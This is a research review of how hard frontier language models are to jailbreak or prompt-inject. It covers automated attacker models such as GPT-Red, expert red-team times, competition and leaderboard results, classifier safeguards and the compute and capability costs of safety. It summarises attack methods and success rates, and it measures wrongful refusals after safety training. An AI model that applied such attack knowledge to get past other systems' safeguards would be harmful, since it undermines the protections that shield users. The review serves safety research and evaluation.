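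In *Large Reasoning Models Are Autonomous Jailbreak Agents*, Hagendorff, Derner and Oliver (2025) tested four reasoning models as attackers and found very large differences between them. Each attacker tried to get nine other models to answer 70 harmful requests in ten-turn conversations, with no human help after the initial instructions. For 97% of the requests, at least one of the 36 attacker-target pairings produced an answer with the highest possible harm score. When asked directly, no target gave such answers to more than about 4% of the requests.

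The 97% is the combined result of all the attackers against all the targets, so it is much higher than the success rate of a typical conversation. DeepSeek-R1 got a top-scoring answer from at least one target on 90% of requests, Grok 3 Mini on 87% and Gemini 2.5 Flash on 71%, but Qwen3 235B on only 13%. Qwen3 often revealed its strategy to the target, or confused its role and tried to prevent the jailbreak. Neither mistake would necessarily lower its score on an academic test. The targets varied just as much, with at least one attacker getting a top-scoring answer from DeepSeek-V3 on 90% of requests and from Claude 4 Sonnet on 3%.

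Training a model to attack can make a bigger difference than choosing a more capable one. In *David vs. Goliath* (2026), reinforcement learning raised one attacker's success rate on very difficult, unseen tasks from 1.7% to 67% for a single attempt, and from 15% to 80% within ten attempts. On the median curve, an untrained attacker would have to gain about 2.8 units of capability to improve its single-attempt rate this much, for example by going from 50% to 94% on the benchmark. This conversion is rough because the tasks and targets were different, but attack training is unlikely to raise an academic score by nearly that much. The survey *Jailbreaking and Mitigation of Vulnerabilities in Large Language Models* (2024) describes trained attackers with only 1 billion parameters that succeeded against much larger models, although models that small would have almost no chance according to the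 capability-gap curve.

OpenAI has trained an attacker on a far larger scale. GPT-Red began as a copy of GPT-5.5 and specialises in prompt injections, which are instructions an attacker plants in a model's input to override those of its developer or user. An indirect prompt injection is hidden in material the model reads during a task, such as an email or web page. OpenAI's *GPT‑Red* (2026) compares this attacker with humans on indirect prompt injection scenarios from the same public competition, none of which GPT-Red had seen in training. GPT-Red succeeded against GPT-5.1 in 84% of the scenarios, compared with 13% for humans.

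Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues (2026) found in *GPT-Red* that the ordinary GPT-5.5 did about as well as the humans when it had to write an attack without testing it first. It did much better when it could test drafts on the target, and GPT-Red, which could also test drafts, did better still. Much of the lead over humans therefore came from practice against the target and specialised training rather than general capability. Wallace and colleagues also caution that GPT-Red isn't better than humans at everything, since people may find scenarios or kinds of attack that it doesn't consider.

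### Fixed and improving attackers

If attackers improve along with their targets, the curve no longer predicts a fall in attack success. Suppose the best available attacker is one unit less capable than a new model and succeeds 7% of the time. The developer then releases a successor that is one unit more capable. The table shows how the success rate against the successor depends on how much the attacker improves in the meantime. The last column gives the change in damage per successful attack that would keep expected harm the same if the number of attacks doesn't change.

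| Attacker's gain | New gap | Attack success | Damage per success that keeps expected harm the same |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | −2 | 1.4% | × 5.3 |
| Half a unit | −1.5 | 3.3% | × 2.3 |
| One unit | −1 | 7.4% | × 1 |
| One and a half units | −0.5 | 16% | × 0.46 |

If attackers don't improve, expected harm falls unless a successful attack on the new model does more than about five times as much damage. When expected harm falls, the requirement curve may slope downwards. If attackers keep pace with the models, their success rate stays at 7%, and the developer has to do extra work to offset any increase in damage per successful attack. If attackers improve faster than the models, the developer has to do extra work even when that damage doesn't increase.

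This analysis uses the median curve as measured, so it includes the effect of any safety training the developers of the 29 targets had already done. If more capable targets were safer partly because of that training, the training counts toward the total safety work required, and that total might not fall as targets become more capable, even against a fixed attacker.

A model already in use can also become less safe without changing, because attackers improve. The same model that resists 93% of attacks at release would resist only 69% once attackers gained one unit of capability, and 28% once they gained two. Panfilov and colleagues warn that increasingly capable open models raise the risks for existing systems, and Hagendorff and colleagues expect each new generation of reasoning models to be useful for attacking earlier ones. A company that runs a model on its own computers can retrain or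 withdraw it. It can't do either for copies that people have downloaded, so the safety work before such a release has to allow for more capable future attackers.

OpenAI trained GPT-Red, an attacker, alongside a varied group of defender models, a rare example of both sides improving together. It rewarded the attacker for valid attacks that worked, and the defenders for resisting them and finishing their original tasks. In smaller controlled experiments, Wallace and colleagues saved versions of an attacker and a defender at different stages of similar training and tested them against each other. Later attackers did better than earlier ones against nearly every version of the defender, so a defender that had stopped improving would have become steadily easier to break.

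Defenders became robust faster, and ended up more robust, when they trained against an attacker that was also learning than against a fixed one. Testing only against a fixed attacker can therefore give a developer a misleadingly good result, and training only against one can produce a weaker model.

OpenAI then used GPT-Red's attacks to train GPT-5.6. In the competition scenarios, GPT-Red's success rate fell with successive models from GPT-5.3 onwards and was below 4% per attempt against GPT-5.6. On a separate set of direct prompt injections, which come from the user and not from outside material, OpenAI reports a failure rate of 0.05% for the version called GPT-5.6 Sol. At that rate, an attacker who made 1,000 independent attempts would have a 39% chance of succeeding at least once.

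This improvement came from extensive safety work as well as more capable models. Training GPT-Red alone took roughly as much compute as the reinforcement learning stage of a recent GPT-5 model, and earlier versions of the attacker had contributed to the training of several previous models. The low failure rates were also measured against an attacker whose methods GPT-5.6 had trained against. When Wallace and colleagues tested GPT-5.6 on strong attacks and types of task that they had kept out of its training, it resisted between just over 50% and 89% of the attacks, depending on the test. Scoring mistakes may account for some of the failures, but a new attacker with different methods could probably succeed much more often than the 0.05% suggests.

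A developer has an advantage over outside attackers because it can train a strong attacker, keep it private, and use it to improve the next model before outsiders have anything as good. How much this helps depends on how quickly outsiders can train their own. Most of them don't have enough compute to replicate GPT-Red, but the small trained attackers suggest that a useful attacker can take far less.

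Attackers and defenders may also benefit unequally from the same advance in AI. *Does AI Help Cyber Attackers or Defenders?* (2026) compares how well AI agents attack and repair the same vulnerable programs, using 209 publicly known memory-safety flaws and a separate set of cryptographic challenges. Which side did better depended on the test environment, the AI system and the type of weakness. The agents worked alone, so the results don't show how much they would help a human attacker or defender.

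## Have successive frontier systems become harder to break?

Some frontier systems have become much harder to break, especially with requests about biological weapons. The gains are uneven and seem to depend more on how much effort a developer puts into defences than on how capable its models are. The best-known measurements come from the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that works with AI companies to test their models. Its experts act as attackers and record how long it takes them to find a universal jailbreak.

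The AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* (2025) draws on two years of research on more than 30 systems. The institute found a universal jailbreak in every system whose safeguards it tested. Once jailbroken, the models gave forbidden information almost as accurately as similar models with no safeguards.

### From ten minutes to seven hours

In the institute's main comparison, an expert took 10 minutes to break one leading system's safeguards against requests about biological misuse, and over seven hours to break those of another system released six months later. The attack on the first system was already public and worked on 98% of the requests. For the second, the expert had to develop a complex new attack, which worked on 89%.

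The UK government announced this as an improvement "between model generations", but the institute doesn't name the systems or say whether the same company made both. The institute also found large differences between systems tested in the same period. The five-hour time in the table, for the slower of two companies, comes from *State of Jailbreaks* (Davies, 2025), a talk by a member of the institute's testing team.

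| Comparison | Quicker to break | Slower to break |
|---|---|---|
| Systems released six months apart, biological misuse | 10 minutes | Over 7 hours |
| Recent systems from two companies, biological misuse | 30 minutes | 5 hours |
| One system, two kinds of request | 10 minutes (non-biological) | 5 hours (biological) |
| Open and closed models | 20 minutes (open) | 5 hours (closed) |

If different companies made the two systems in the first row, much of the increase could come from differences between the companies rather than from six months of progress.

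Two systems are also too few to establish a trend, because luck affects how long a search takes. If each time comes from a single search, and the chance of success per minute stays constant throughout each search, the 95% interval for the true ratio between the two average times runs from about 1.1 to 1,600. The size of the difference is therefore very uncertain, but a real difference is more likely than the interval suggests, because an expert would presumably have tried known attacks on the second system before inventing a new one.

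The gap between biological and other requests is easier to explain. Some companies add separate monitoring models that detect only one kind of misuse, so protection against other kinds is weaker. Biological misuse may also be easier to block without disrupting legitimate work, because the dangerous requests have fewer harmless uses.

Open models are harder to protect because anyone who downloads one can cheaply remove its refusal training and switch off any monitoring. In 2026, NIST found that the safeguards on Kimi K3, an open Chinese model, did not stop it from helping to develop cyberattacks, although it was much less capable at this than the leading models.

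### What expert hours measure

Davies calls the time needed to break a system "a pretty rough metric". The seven hours include inventing a new attack, while the 10 minutes cover only finding and applying a public one that somebody else had already invented. If another expert learned the new attack before the company fixed the weakness, the second system might also take only minutes to break.

Testers also get better with practice. Davies says that whenever defenders have made progress, the institute's team has developed more sophisticated attacks. If two systems each took five hours to break, but the testers had become twice as fast in between, the second would have taken them ten hours at their earlier speed. Rising times could therefore understate how much defences have improved.

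Automation could have the opposite effect, lowering the recorded hours of expert work even if the defences hadn't changed. In February 2026, the AI Security Institute announced an automated technique that generates universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems. With such a technique, an attack that once took experts hours might take mostly computation.

The institute expects that a novice would take far longer than an expert to develop a similar attack. A requirement of seven hours of expert work could therefore stop many casual attackers, but someone with the right skills could do that work in about one working day. The institute also cautions that a model's compliance doesn't show whether its answer is accurate or usable by a novice.

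The larger problem for the requirement curve is that these hours measure the attacker's effort. The institute attributes most of the improvement to the effort and resources companies have put into their defences, including new safety training, additional monitoring, and faster discovery and repair of universal jailbreaks. It doesn't report how much work this took, so the hours can't be converted into a safety burden.

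The times also don't show whether the risk stayed the same, because a successful jailbreak may now do more harm. In the institute's tests of biological knowledge, models first outperformed experts with PhDs in early 2024 and were up to 60% better by 2025.

### Capability and robustness in a public competition

The institute found little evidence that more capable models resist attacks better even without extra safeguards. Its main data came from a competition it ran with the security company Gray Swan AI in March and April 2025. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) describes the competition's design and results.

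Almost 2,000 people competed for $171,800 in prizes by attacking 22 models from eight companies. The models acted as agents with simulated tools in 44 scenarios. In one, the agent was a medical clerk, and the attacker tried to get it to reveal another patient's records. Participants didn't know which model they were attacking, but they saw the results immediately and could try again. AI judges made the initial decisions, and human experts reviewed appeals when necessary.

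Participants made about 1.8 million attempts, of which over 62,000 (roughly 3.4%) succeeded. They found successful attacks on every model for every type of behaviour tested. The success rate per session was 5.7% for direct attacks and 27.1% for indirect prompt injections.

The organisers then selected 4,700 successful attacks and tried them on 19 models, including some that hadn't been in the competition. A single attempt produced the forbidden behaviour in 20% to 60% of cases, depending on the model. Within ten attempts, the success rate was close to 100% for most models. These attacks had all worked before, so an attacker starting from scratch would probably need more attempts.

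The institute compared the models' average robustness to a selection of the competition's attacks with their scores on GPQA, a difficult science test. More capable models tended to be slightly more robust, with a correlation of about 0.31. In a linear fit, GPQA scores accounted for only about 10% of the variation in robustness (R² = 0.097). For example, o3-mini and o4-mini had similar capabilities but very different attack success rates. GPT-4.5 was about ten times larger than GPT-4o and scored higher on capability tests, but its robustness didn't improve to match.

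Greater capability can create a weakness. If a model understands a language or encoding that its monitoring model doesn't, harmful conversations may get past the monitor. The company would then have to improve the monitor to keep the same level of protection.

More recent scores also show that a less capable model can be well defended. In the security company F5's *CASI and ARS Leaderboards* (2026), Claude Fable 5 scored 98.0 for security and 59.9% for average performance. Claude Haiku 4.5 scored nearly the same for security, at 97.4, but only 23.7% for average performance.

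### Why the capability-gap study found a stronger link

Panfilov and colleagues measured how attack success falls as targets become more capable than their attackers, and found a far stronger relationship. A curve based on the target's capability gave an R² of 0.83. The two results are compatible because the studies measured different things.

The attackers were probably the most important difference. Panfilov and colleagues used language models as attackers, and the best scored about 62% on MMLU-Pro. Some targets were less capable than this attacker and others much more capable, so the comparison included the range where attack success falls sharply. The competition's attackers were thousands of people who could learn from each failure and share the work of finding weaknesses. Few of the competition's targets may have been much more capable than these attackers.

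The studies also summarised attack success differently. Panfilov and colleagues used the highest success rate that any attacker and method achieved against each target. A similar measure would not distinguish between the models in the competition, because participants eventually got every model to show every type of forbidden behaviour. The institute instead used the average success rate of selected attacks, which can still differ between models.

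Panfilov and colleagues also tested a wider range of models, from one with a billion parameters to OpenAI's o3. A wider range usually makes a relationship look stronger, but it probably doesn't explain the whole difference. If the scatter around a straight line stayed the same, the range of capability would have to shrink to about a seventh to reduce R² from 0.83 to 0.097. The studies also used different benchmarks, so the same model could have a different position relative to the others in each.

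Finally, Panfilov and colleagues reduced the effect of differences in safety work by leaving four unusually robust early Llama models out of the fit and giving every target the same safety instructions. This makes the effect of capability easier to isolate, but it removes some of the variation that matters when comparing real products. The R² of 0.83 therefore applies to most of the tested models, under similar instructions and against limited attackers. The 0.097 is better evidence about whether a capability score predicts how well a company's system will resist human attackers.

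### Universal jailbreaks in 2026

In mid-2026, companies still differed greatly in how hard their systems were to break. For FAR.AI's *AI Security Leaderboard*, Timm, Struppek and colleagues (2026) tested leading systems with 1,500 combinations of 67 known techniques. They generated 1,000 of these at random, and an experienced red-teamer chose the other 500. They counted a combination as a universal jailbreak if it worked on more than 75% of the requests in at least one of five areas: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear, explosive, and cyber threats.

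| System | Universal jailbreaks among 1,000 random combinations | Among 500 expert combinations | Estimated cost of finding one by random search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 | $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 | $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | Over $14,000 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | Over $14,000 |

The last two costs are statistical lower limits, because the researchers found no universal jailbreak. None of the 1,000 random combinations was one, but the true rate could still be as high as about three in 1,000. The costs apply only to this search method and aren't what attackers would pay for a jailbreak.

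The results provide less evidence about progress from one generation to the next. The predecessors of the two strongest systems, Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, also had no universal jailbreaks in the test, so it couldn't detect any improvement. From Grok 4.3 to Grok 4.5, the number of biological jailbreaks among the expert combinations fell from ten to zero. In the other four areas, Grok 4.5 had about as many as Grok 4.3 or more, and random search found more overall.

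The test used only attacks fixed in advance, not the more resource-intensive methods that adapt to the model's answers. Finding no jailbreak is therefore consistent with the institute's experts having broken every system they tested. In a human-checked sample, the automatic scoring missed about 24% of successful attacks and wrongly counted 2.3% of unsuccessful ones as successful, so the counts of successful attacks are more likely to be too low than too high.

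Repairs made after launch also affect how a system compares with its predecessor. Anthropic launched Fable 5 in June 2026 with safeguards that pass some risky queries to the less capable Opus 4.8 (Anthropic, *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5*, 2026). On 1 July, Poireault reported that a jailbreak technique had prompted US export controls, and that a new classifier now blocked the technique "in over 99% of cases" (*Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails*, 2026). Timm and colleagues tested Fable 5 about two weeks later, so their result doesn't show how robust the model was at launch.

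FAR.AI's earlier work with OpenAI allows a clearer comparison between generations. *Scaling Our Impact, Accelerating Critical Research* reports that FAR.AI's testers found GPT-5 better protected than o3 against chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear misuse. They still bypassed all of GPT-5's real-time safeguards, and OpenAI addressed the weakness before release.

*Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) attributes the most robust safeguards to more than a year of steady investment and argues that other companies could now match them using publicly described methods. If so, they could skip some of the research but would still have to build and maintain the defences. Until they do, an attacker whom Fable 5 refuses can try Grok 4.5 instead, so improving the best safeguards may do little to reduce the overall risk from capabilities that systems with weaker safeguards also have.

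Some systems are much easier to break in a long conversation than in a single exchange. When Cisco tested 15 models in both settings, attack success rose from 2.2% in single exchanges to 11.2% in long conversations for Claude Opus 4.5, and from 2.7% to 24.7% for GPT-5.4. For Grok 4.1 Fast, attack success in long conversations was 45 points lower with reasoning mode on, a larger difference than many comparisons between model generations would show.

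### Prompt injection across Claude generations

Anthropic's system cards, the technical reports it publishes with new models, include prompt-injection results for different numbers of attempts. In the February 2026 card for Claude Opus 4.6, the results varied widely by setting. According to VentureBeat, no attack succeeded in a restricted coding environment, even within 200 attempts. When the model controlled a computer through its graphical interface, the success rate was 17.8% for one attempt and 78.6% within 200. Additional safeguards reduced the 200-attempt rate to 57.1%.

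Two months later, Claude Mythos Preview did much better on a benchmark built from the 2025 competition. *Prompt Injection Robustness*, an unofficial summary of the results, gives an attack success rate of 0.1% for one attempt and close to zero within 100. It gives roughly 18% for one attempt on Opus 4.6. Single attempts had succeeded in 20% to 60% of cases against the models tested for the original competition paper. The two tests are only roughly comparable, because the newer one covered 19 scenarios instead of 44 and the organisers had planned to keep updating the attacks.

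The next generation improved further on some tests. Digital Applied (2026), a company blog that summarises the Fable 5 system card, reports that adaptive attacks on coding tasks succeeded 0.41% of the time against Fable 5 and 2.09% against Opus 4.8, with 200 attempts allowed per scenario. But Anthropic describes Mythos 5, which has the same underlying model as Fable 5, as broadly comparable to its predecessors in resisting attacks on agents. Mythos 5 scored between Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview on coding and computer-use safety, and achieved the best result so far on Gray Swan's prompt-injection benchmark.

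In the coding results, the attack success rate was zero for Opus 4.6, 2.09% for Opus 4.8 and 0.41% for Fable 5. Only the last two figures come from a direct comparison. The Opus 4.6 figure comes from a different report and possibly a different set of attacks, so the apparent loss of robustness between Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.8 may not be real.

The tests are also becoming too easy. Wallace and colleagues developed GPT-Red, OpenAI's automated attacker, partly because the company's latest models had already saturated the common robustness tests. A stronger attacker can reveal differences that those tests miss, but measuring progress between generations requires running the same attacker, with the same number of attempts, against old and new models.

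## What do developers pay for safety, in compute and in lost capability?

Developers publish too little to show how their safety spending changes with the capability of their models. The available figures suggest that safety training takes little compute, that running safeguards on every request takes more, and that the compute a safeguard needs can fall quickly. Safety training can also make a model worse at reasoning, but how much worse depends heavily on the method.

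### Why post-training compute is not safety compute

The clearest early figures are for InstructGPT, which OpenAI made by fine-tuning GPT-3. Pre-training GPT-3 took 3,640 petaflop/s-days, where one petaflop/s-day is a day of computing at 10^15 operations per second. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022) reports that the largest InstructGPT took another 4.9 petaflop/s-days of supervised fine-tuning and 60 of reinforcement learning. Together these come to about 1.8% of pre-training compute.

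Much of that training made the model more useful rather than safer. *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (2023) notes that a 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT model beat the original 175-billion-parameter GPT-3 on three benchmarks. The paper estimates that this gain is equivalent to increasing pretraining compute by more than 130 times. Counting all post-training as safety work would therefore greatly overstate how much compute safety takes.

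Developers now also use post-training to teach models to reason, which can raise post-training's share of compute without any extra safety work. *Safety Tax* (Huang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) describes how DeepSeek trained its reasoning model R1 with large-scale reinforcement learning for reasoning, then with a second stage meant to make the model more helpful and harmless while also refining its reasoning. Because that stage had several aims, even a full breakdown of compute by stage wouldn't show how much was for safety.

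Post-training compute also doesn't include safety work outside post-training, such as filtering the pretraining data, training an attacker like GPT-Red, and monitoring the finished model.

### What companies disclose

No developer publishes how much compute it uses for safety on each successive model. The closest available figure is Anthropic's estimate that safety work used about 6% of its AI research and development compute between 13 and 20 July 2026, as reported in EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July* (2026). The estimate comes from Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, which proposes compute allocation as one of three measures that would help the public follow AI development.

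One week can't show a trend. If a large training run had doubled other research compute that week, the safety share would have dropped to about 3% with no change in the safety work. The 6% is also a share of research compute, so it probably excludes safeguards that run while the model serves customers.

Constantin (2026) reported in August that OpenAI had paused some frontier training and that its new safety monitoring would add about 20% to compute (*OpenAI's safety monitoring adds about 20% compute overhead*). This overhead is separate from the 20% of its compute that OpenAI pledged to safety research in 2023. The pause also adds calendar time.

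Companies usually don't publish the total compute behind each model either. Ritchie (2026) points out in *AI leaders say they want to be transparent* that companies know how much compute they used to train each model and could publish the figure immediately. Until they do, nobody outside can convert a safety budget into a share of training compute. Companies that are raising money may also prefer not to draw attention to what they give up for safety. Mowshowitz (2026) thinks, in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, that Anthropic's share filing plays down its willingness to make real sacrifices for safety, partly to sound like a normal company.

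Any published safety share would depend on what the company counts as safety. Westover and Sheffield (2026), in *How should we define “capabilities activities” for the purpose of pacing?*, want to limit the compute that companies use to improve capabilities. They think the boundary of capability work is too fuzzy to classify every activity by its real effect. They would rather count doubtful work as capability work, because companies under a limit would be tempted to label it as something else. A company that wants to look careful would also be tempted to count doubtful work as safety when it reports its safety share.

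*Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen, 2026) proposes that companies log the purpose of each workload and publish the totals. It estimates that strict auditing could limit the error to about 6%, even if companies tried to cheat. An error of that size could be as large as all of Anthropic's reported safety spending.

Some people have proposed spending targets without waiting for better data. In *We need commitments for 25% compute for safety by 205 ECI points*, ptd (2026) proposes that safety's share of compute reach 25% by the time models score 205 on ECI, a capability index, and keep rising after that. GPT-6 Astra scored 169. The 25% figure comes from nuclear plants, where safety often accounts for at least 20–30% of capital costs. ptd also assumes that danger doubles every five points, but admits this is an oversimplification. If it did, danger would grow about 150-fold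 between 169 and 205, and ptd accepts that 25% wouldn't be enough.

How much a company loses by giving compute to safety research also depends on where it takes that compute from. Gan (2026), in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, uses an economic model to compare taking it from customers with taking it from capability research. Customers lose out either way, because slower capability research makes them wait longer for better models. But it also gives safety researchers more time before each new capability arrives. In the model, taking compute from customers is the better choice when the finished frontier systems would benefit them greatly. Otherwise, it makes sense to take some from capability research as well. These results depend on assumed values for the danger and the speed of safety research, so they aren't evidence of how much developers actually give up for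 safety.

### The falling price of a safeguard

The best data on the compute and capability lost to safety come from Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers, separate models that check conversations and block dangerous ones. Anthropic trains them on artificial examples based on written rules about what to allow. *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) reports that the first version added 23.7% to the compute needed to run the protected model and raised the refusal rate by 0.38 percentage points on a sample of 5,000 ordinary conversations.

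Unlike training, a classifier uses compute on every request. If serving a model over its lifetime took as much compute as pretraining it, a 23.7% classifier overhead would equal 23.7% of pretraining compute, about 13 times the share used for InstructGPT's post-training.

*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) compared this approach with three newer designs. It counted an attack as a high-risk vulnerability if the attack got detailed answers to more than five of eight questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons.

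| System | Compute relative to earlier system | High-risk vulnerabilities per 1,000 attempts (number found) | Share of real traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier generation | 100% | 0.0187 (13) | 0.073% |
| One classifier that reads question and answer together | 150% | 0.0089 (2) | 0.038% |
| Small classifier first, larger one if needed | 27.8% | 0.0088 (5) | 0.036% |
| Probe first, classifier if needed | 3.5% | 0.0051 (1) | 0.050% |

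The first change increased the compute the system needed. The earlier generation checked questions and answers separately, so attackers could get past it with a disguised answer that made sense only alongside the question. Checking them together closed this gap, but a larger model now had to check every answer.

The third design saves compute by having a small classifier screen all traffic and pass only about 10% of it to the larger one. More efficient software and a newer underlying model also cut the compute needed to run the larger classifier to about a third.

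The final design replaces the small classifier with a linear probe, a simple calculation on the protected model's internal activity. The model produces this activity anyway, so the probe adds almost no compute. For a model with 27 billion parameters, the probe takes about 377,000 operations per token, compared with 8 billion for a separate classifier with 4 billion parameters. The probe passes about 5.5% of traffic to a full classifier.

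Overall, the new system uses about one twenty-ninth of the earlier generation's compute. Cunningham and colleagues report only relative costs for it, but if the earlier generation still added 23.7%, the new system adds less than 1%. The new system's refusal rate was 0.05%, about a third lower than the earlier generation's 0.073% in the same comparison. The paper also contrasts the 0.05% with the 0.38% reported in 2025, which makes the improvement look larger because the two figures are not like for like.

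The gain in robustness is also less certain than the reduction in overhead. Testers found one high-risk vulnerability in about 198,000 attempts, so the 95% interval for the true rate extends to about 0.028 per 1,000 attempts, above the earlier generation's measured rate. Expert testers outside the paid programme also found universal jailbreaks for the two-classifier design, though this took substantial effort and automated tools.

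Even if the protection only stayed the same, its overhead fell steeply in about a year while the protected models became more capable. For this type of misuse, the overhead needed to protect a model of a given capability therefore fell. A forecast based on the 2025 overhead would have been far too high by January 2026.

The probe's share of compute should also shrink as models grow. Its operations increase with the number of layers times the model's width, while the model's own operations increase roughly with the number of layers times the width squared, so doubling the width would halve the probe's share. The full classifier's share may not stay so low, because the company might have to enlarge it to keep up with a more capable model.

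### Longer reasoning as a defence

A reasoning model can also use more compute by thinking longer before it answers. In *Trading Inference-Time Compute for Adversarial Robustness*, Zaremba, Nitishinskaya and colleagues (2025) tested whether this makes OpenAI's o1-preview and o1-mini harder to attack, without adversarial training for the tasks. They varied both the amount of reasoning and the attacker's effort.

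When the rules were clear, more reasoning often reduced attack success towards zero. In one task, the model had to solve an arithmetic problem while ignoring an inserted instruction to answer 42. In another, it had to answer a question using a web page that contained planted instructions.

Longer reasoning was a much less reliable defense against requests for harmful information. Even human judges often disagree about whether an answer to such a request breaks the rules, and attackers could find wordings that the rules did not clearly forbid. More reasoning helps a model apply the rules but doesn't resolve this ambiguity.

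*Does More Inference-Time Compute Really Help Robustness?* (Wu, Xiang and colleagues, 2025) found a similar pattern in 12 open models with 7 to 32 billion parameters, using reasoning budgets from 100 to 16,000 tokens. Raising the budget increased the share of prompt injections that QwQ-32B resisted from about 35% to 75%. Resistance to harmful requests barely changed, and stayed at around 70% for Qwen3-8B.

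That improvement for QwQ-32B required up to 160 times as much reasoning, a far larger overhead than any of the classifiers added. But that figure is measured from a baseline of 100 tokens, which is unrealistically short, and longer reasoning usually improves ordinary answers too. A company that already uses long reasoning to make its model more capable may get the extra robustness without additional compute.

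The benefit can reverse if attackers can see the reasoning. When Wu and colleagues scored the reasoning text instead of the final answer, one 14-billion-parameter model's resistance to prompt injection fell from about 90% at the smallest reasoning budget to below 20% at the largest. Resistance to harmful requests fell by 20 to 40 percentage points across the models.

The risk grows with length, as it does with repeated attempts, because every extra token is another chance to write something harmful. If each token has a one-in-10,000 chance of being harmful, a 100-token response has about a 1% chance of containing at least one harmful token, and a 16,000-token response has about an 80% chance.

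Harmful text in a model's reasoning isn't always a practical danger. An attacker can steal a password just by reading it in the reasoning, but an attacker who wants to control the final answer may gain nothing from harmful text there. Companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google hide the full reasoning, but attackers may still be able to extract it indirectly, and a model that uses tools while reasoning could do something harmful before it gives its answer.

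### From a tax on small models to a tax on reasoning

The other part of the safety tax is lost capability, which *SAVeR²* (2026) measures as the drop in a model's reasoning score. Early tests suggested that large models might avoid this loss. In *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment* (2021), a prompt designed to make models helpful, honest and harmless lowered small models' scores on coding tests but raised the scores of models with 13 and 52 billion parameters. On Lambada, a test of predicting the last word of a passage, the prompt lowered scores slightly, and the drop didn't clearly depend on model size.

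*Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022) found a similar split after actual training. Small models got worse on a wide range of tests. Models with 13 and 52 billion parameters improved when given no worked examples and stayed about the same when given some.

A stricter alignment target can cause a larger loss of capability even when model size stays the same. *Mitigating the Alignment Tax of RLHF* (2023) found a substantial loss that grew as training moved models closer to human preferences. The most efficient remedy was to average the model's parameters from before and after training, which recovered some of the lost ability.

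Later results for reasoning models were much worse. Huang and colleagues trained s1.1, a 32-billion-parameter model, on 1,000 safety examples. Each example in one dataset contained a long chain of reasoning, while those in the other had a short, fixed thought followed immediately by a refusal.

| Stage | Average reasoning score | Harmful answers |
|---|---|---|
| Before reasoning training | 40.8% | 16.7% |
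| After reasoning training | 63.4% | 60.4% |
| Then safety training with long reasoning | 56.3% | 30.8% |
| Or safety training with short refusals | 32.5% | 0.8% |

The safety training used little compute, only 10 to 15 minutes on eight high-end chips. But training on the short refusals lowered reasoning accuracy by 31 points, leaving the model worse at reasoning than before it had any reasoning training.

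The model trained on the long examples lost only seven points, but it still gave harmful answers to 31% of the test questions. A fair comparison would measure the loss at the same level of safety. A model can also lose capability without becoming safer. In LIMO, another 32-billion-parameter model, the long examples reduced accuracy on a difficult science test from 49% to 41%, while the harmful answer rate rose from 29.5% to 30.5%.

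The tax may arise partly because this type of training makes a model imitate answers it wouldn't have written itself. *Reducing the Safety Tax in LLM Safety Alignment with On-Policy Self-Distillation* (2026) instead has the model write its own answers. A frozen copy of the model, which is also given safety instructions, then provides corrections token by token. Across five model sizes, this gave a better balance of safety and reasoning than older methods. The improvement was largest in the smallest models, at 8.9 points with 1.5 billion parameters and 5.5 points with 0.6 billion.

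In September 2026, Liu, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *EOPSA*, refined this method by training on only about 2% of the tokens, such as those where an answer turns from compliance to refusal. They reported these results for Qwen3 models:

| Parameters | Harmful requests resisted, before and after | Change in reasoning score, in points | Harmless requests refused, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
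| 1.7B | 54% → 91% | −1.1 | 0.2% → 6.2% |
| 4B | 71% → 98% | −0.4 | 1.2% → 6.2% |
| 14B | 80% → 99% | −0.5 | 1.6% → 6.6% |
| 32B | 74% → 99.7% | −0.3 | 1.4% → 7.4% |

Most of the older methods tested also reduced reasoning ability less in the larger of two small models. For one method, the loss fell from 5.5 points at 1.7 billion parameters to 2.0 points at 4 billion, and for another it fell from 2.5 to 0.6. For GRPO, a common form of reinforcement learning, the loss was 2.8 points at both sizes.

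The differences between the larger models in the table are too small to show a trend. Scores on individual reasoning tests often varied by a point or more between repeated runs, and the researchers chose the best saved version of each model for the final evaluation. The two larger models scored above 94% on two of the four tests before and after training, so a modest loss on harder problems might not show up in those scores.

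Most of the remaining loss in usefulness is from wrongful refusals, which rose at every model size. The test requests are harmless but often contain sensitive words, so ordinary users would probably see far fewer refusals. Still, looking only at the reasoning scores would make it seem that the loss had almost disappeared.

At 32 billion parameters, the reported capability loss ranges from about 0.3 to 31 points. The two studies used different models and tests, but the gap is so large that the training method probably explains much of it. Any trend with model size would be hard to see unless researchers used the same method at every size.

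### Removing knowledge before training

A developer can also deliberately give up a dangerous capability by removing the relevant material from the pretraining data. Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, found that this becomes more effective as models grow. Their largest model, with 1.8 billion parameters, was too small to test dangerous abilities, so as a stand-in they tried to remove medical knowledge while preserving knowledge of related subjects such as biology.

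The usual way to filter training data is to discard whole documents, which can remove a document on another subject because of a few medical sentences. Rathi and Radford instead used a classifier to label each token, then either hid the medical tokens from the model or left them in its input without training it to predict them. For the same loss of medical knowledge, filtering tokens reduced the model's knowledge of biology less than filtering documents did.

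At 1.8 billion parameters, a model trained with the tokens hidden predicted medical text only as well as an unfiltered model trained with one seven-thousandth of the compute. Removing whole documents instead made the fraction about one-thirtieth. Both effects were weaker in smaller models, down to 61 million parameters.

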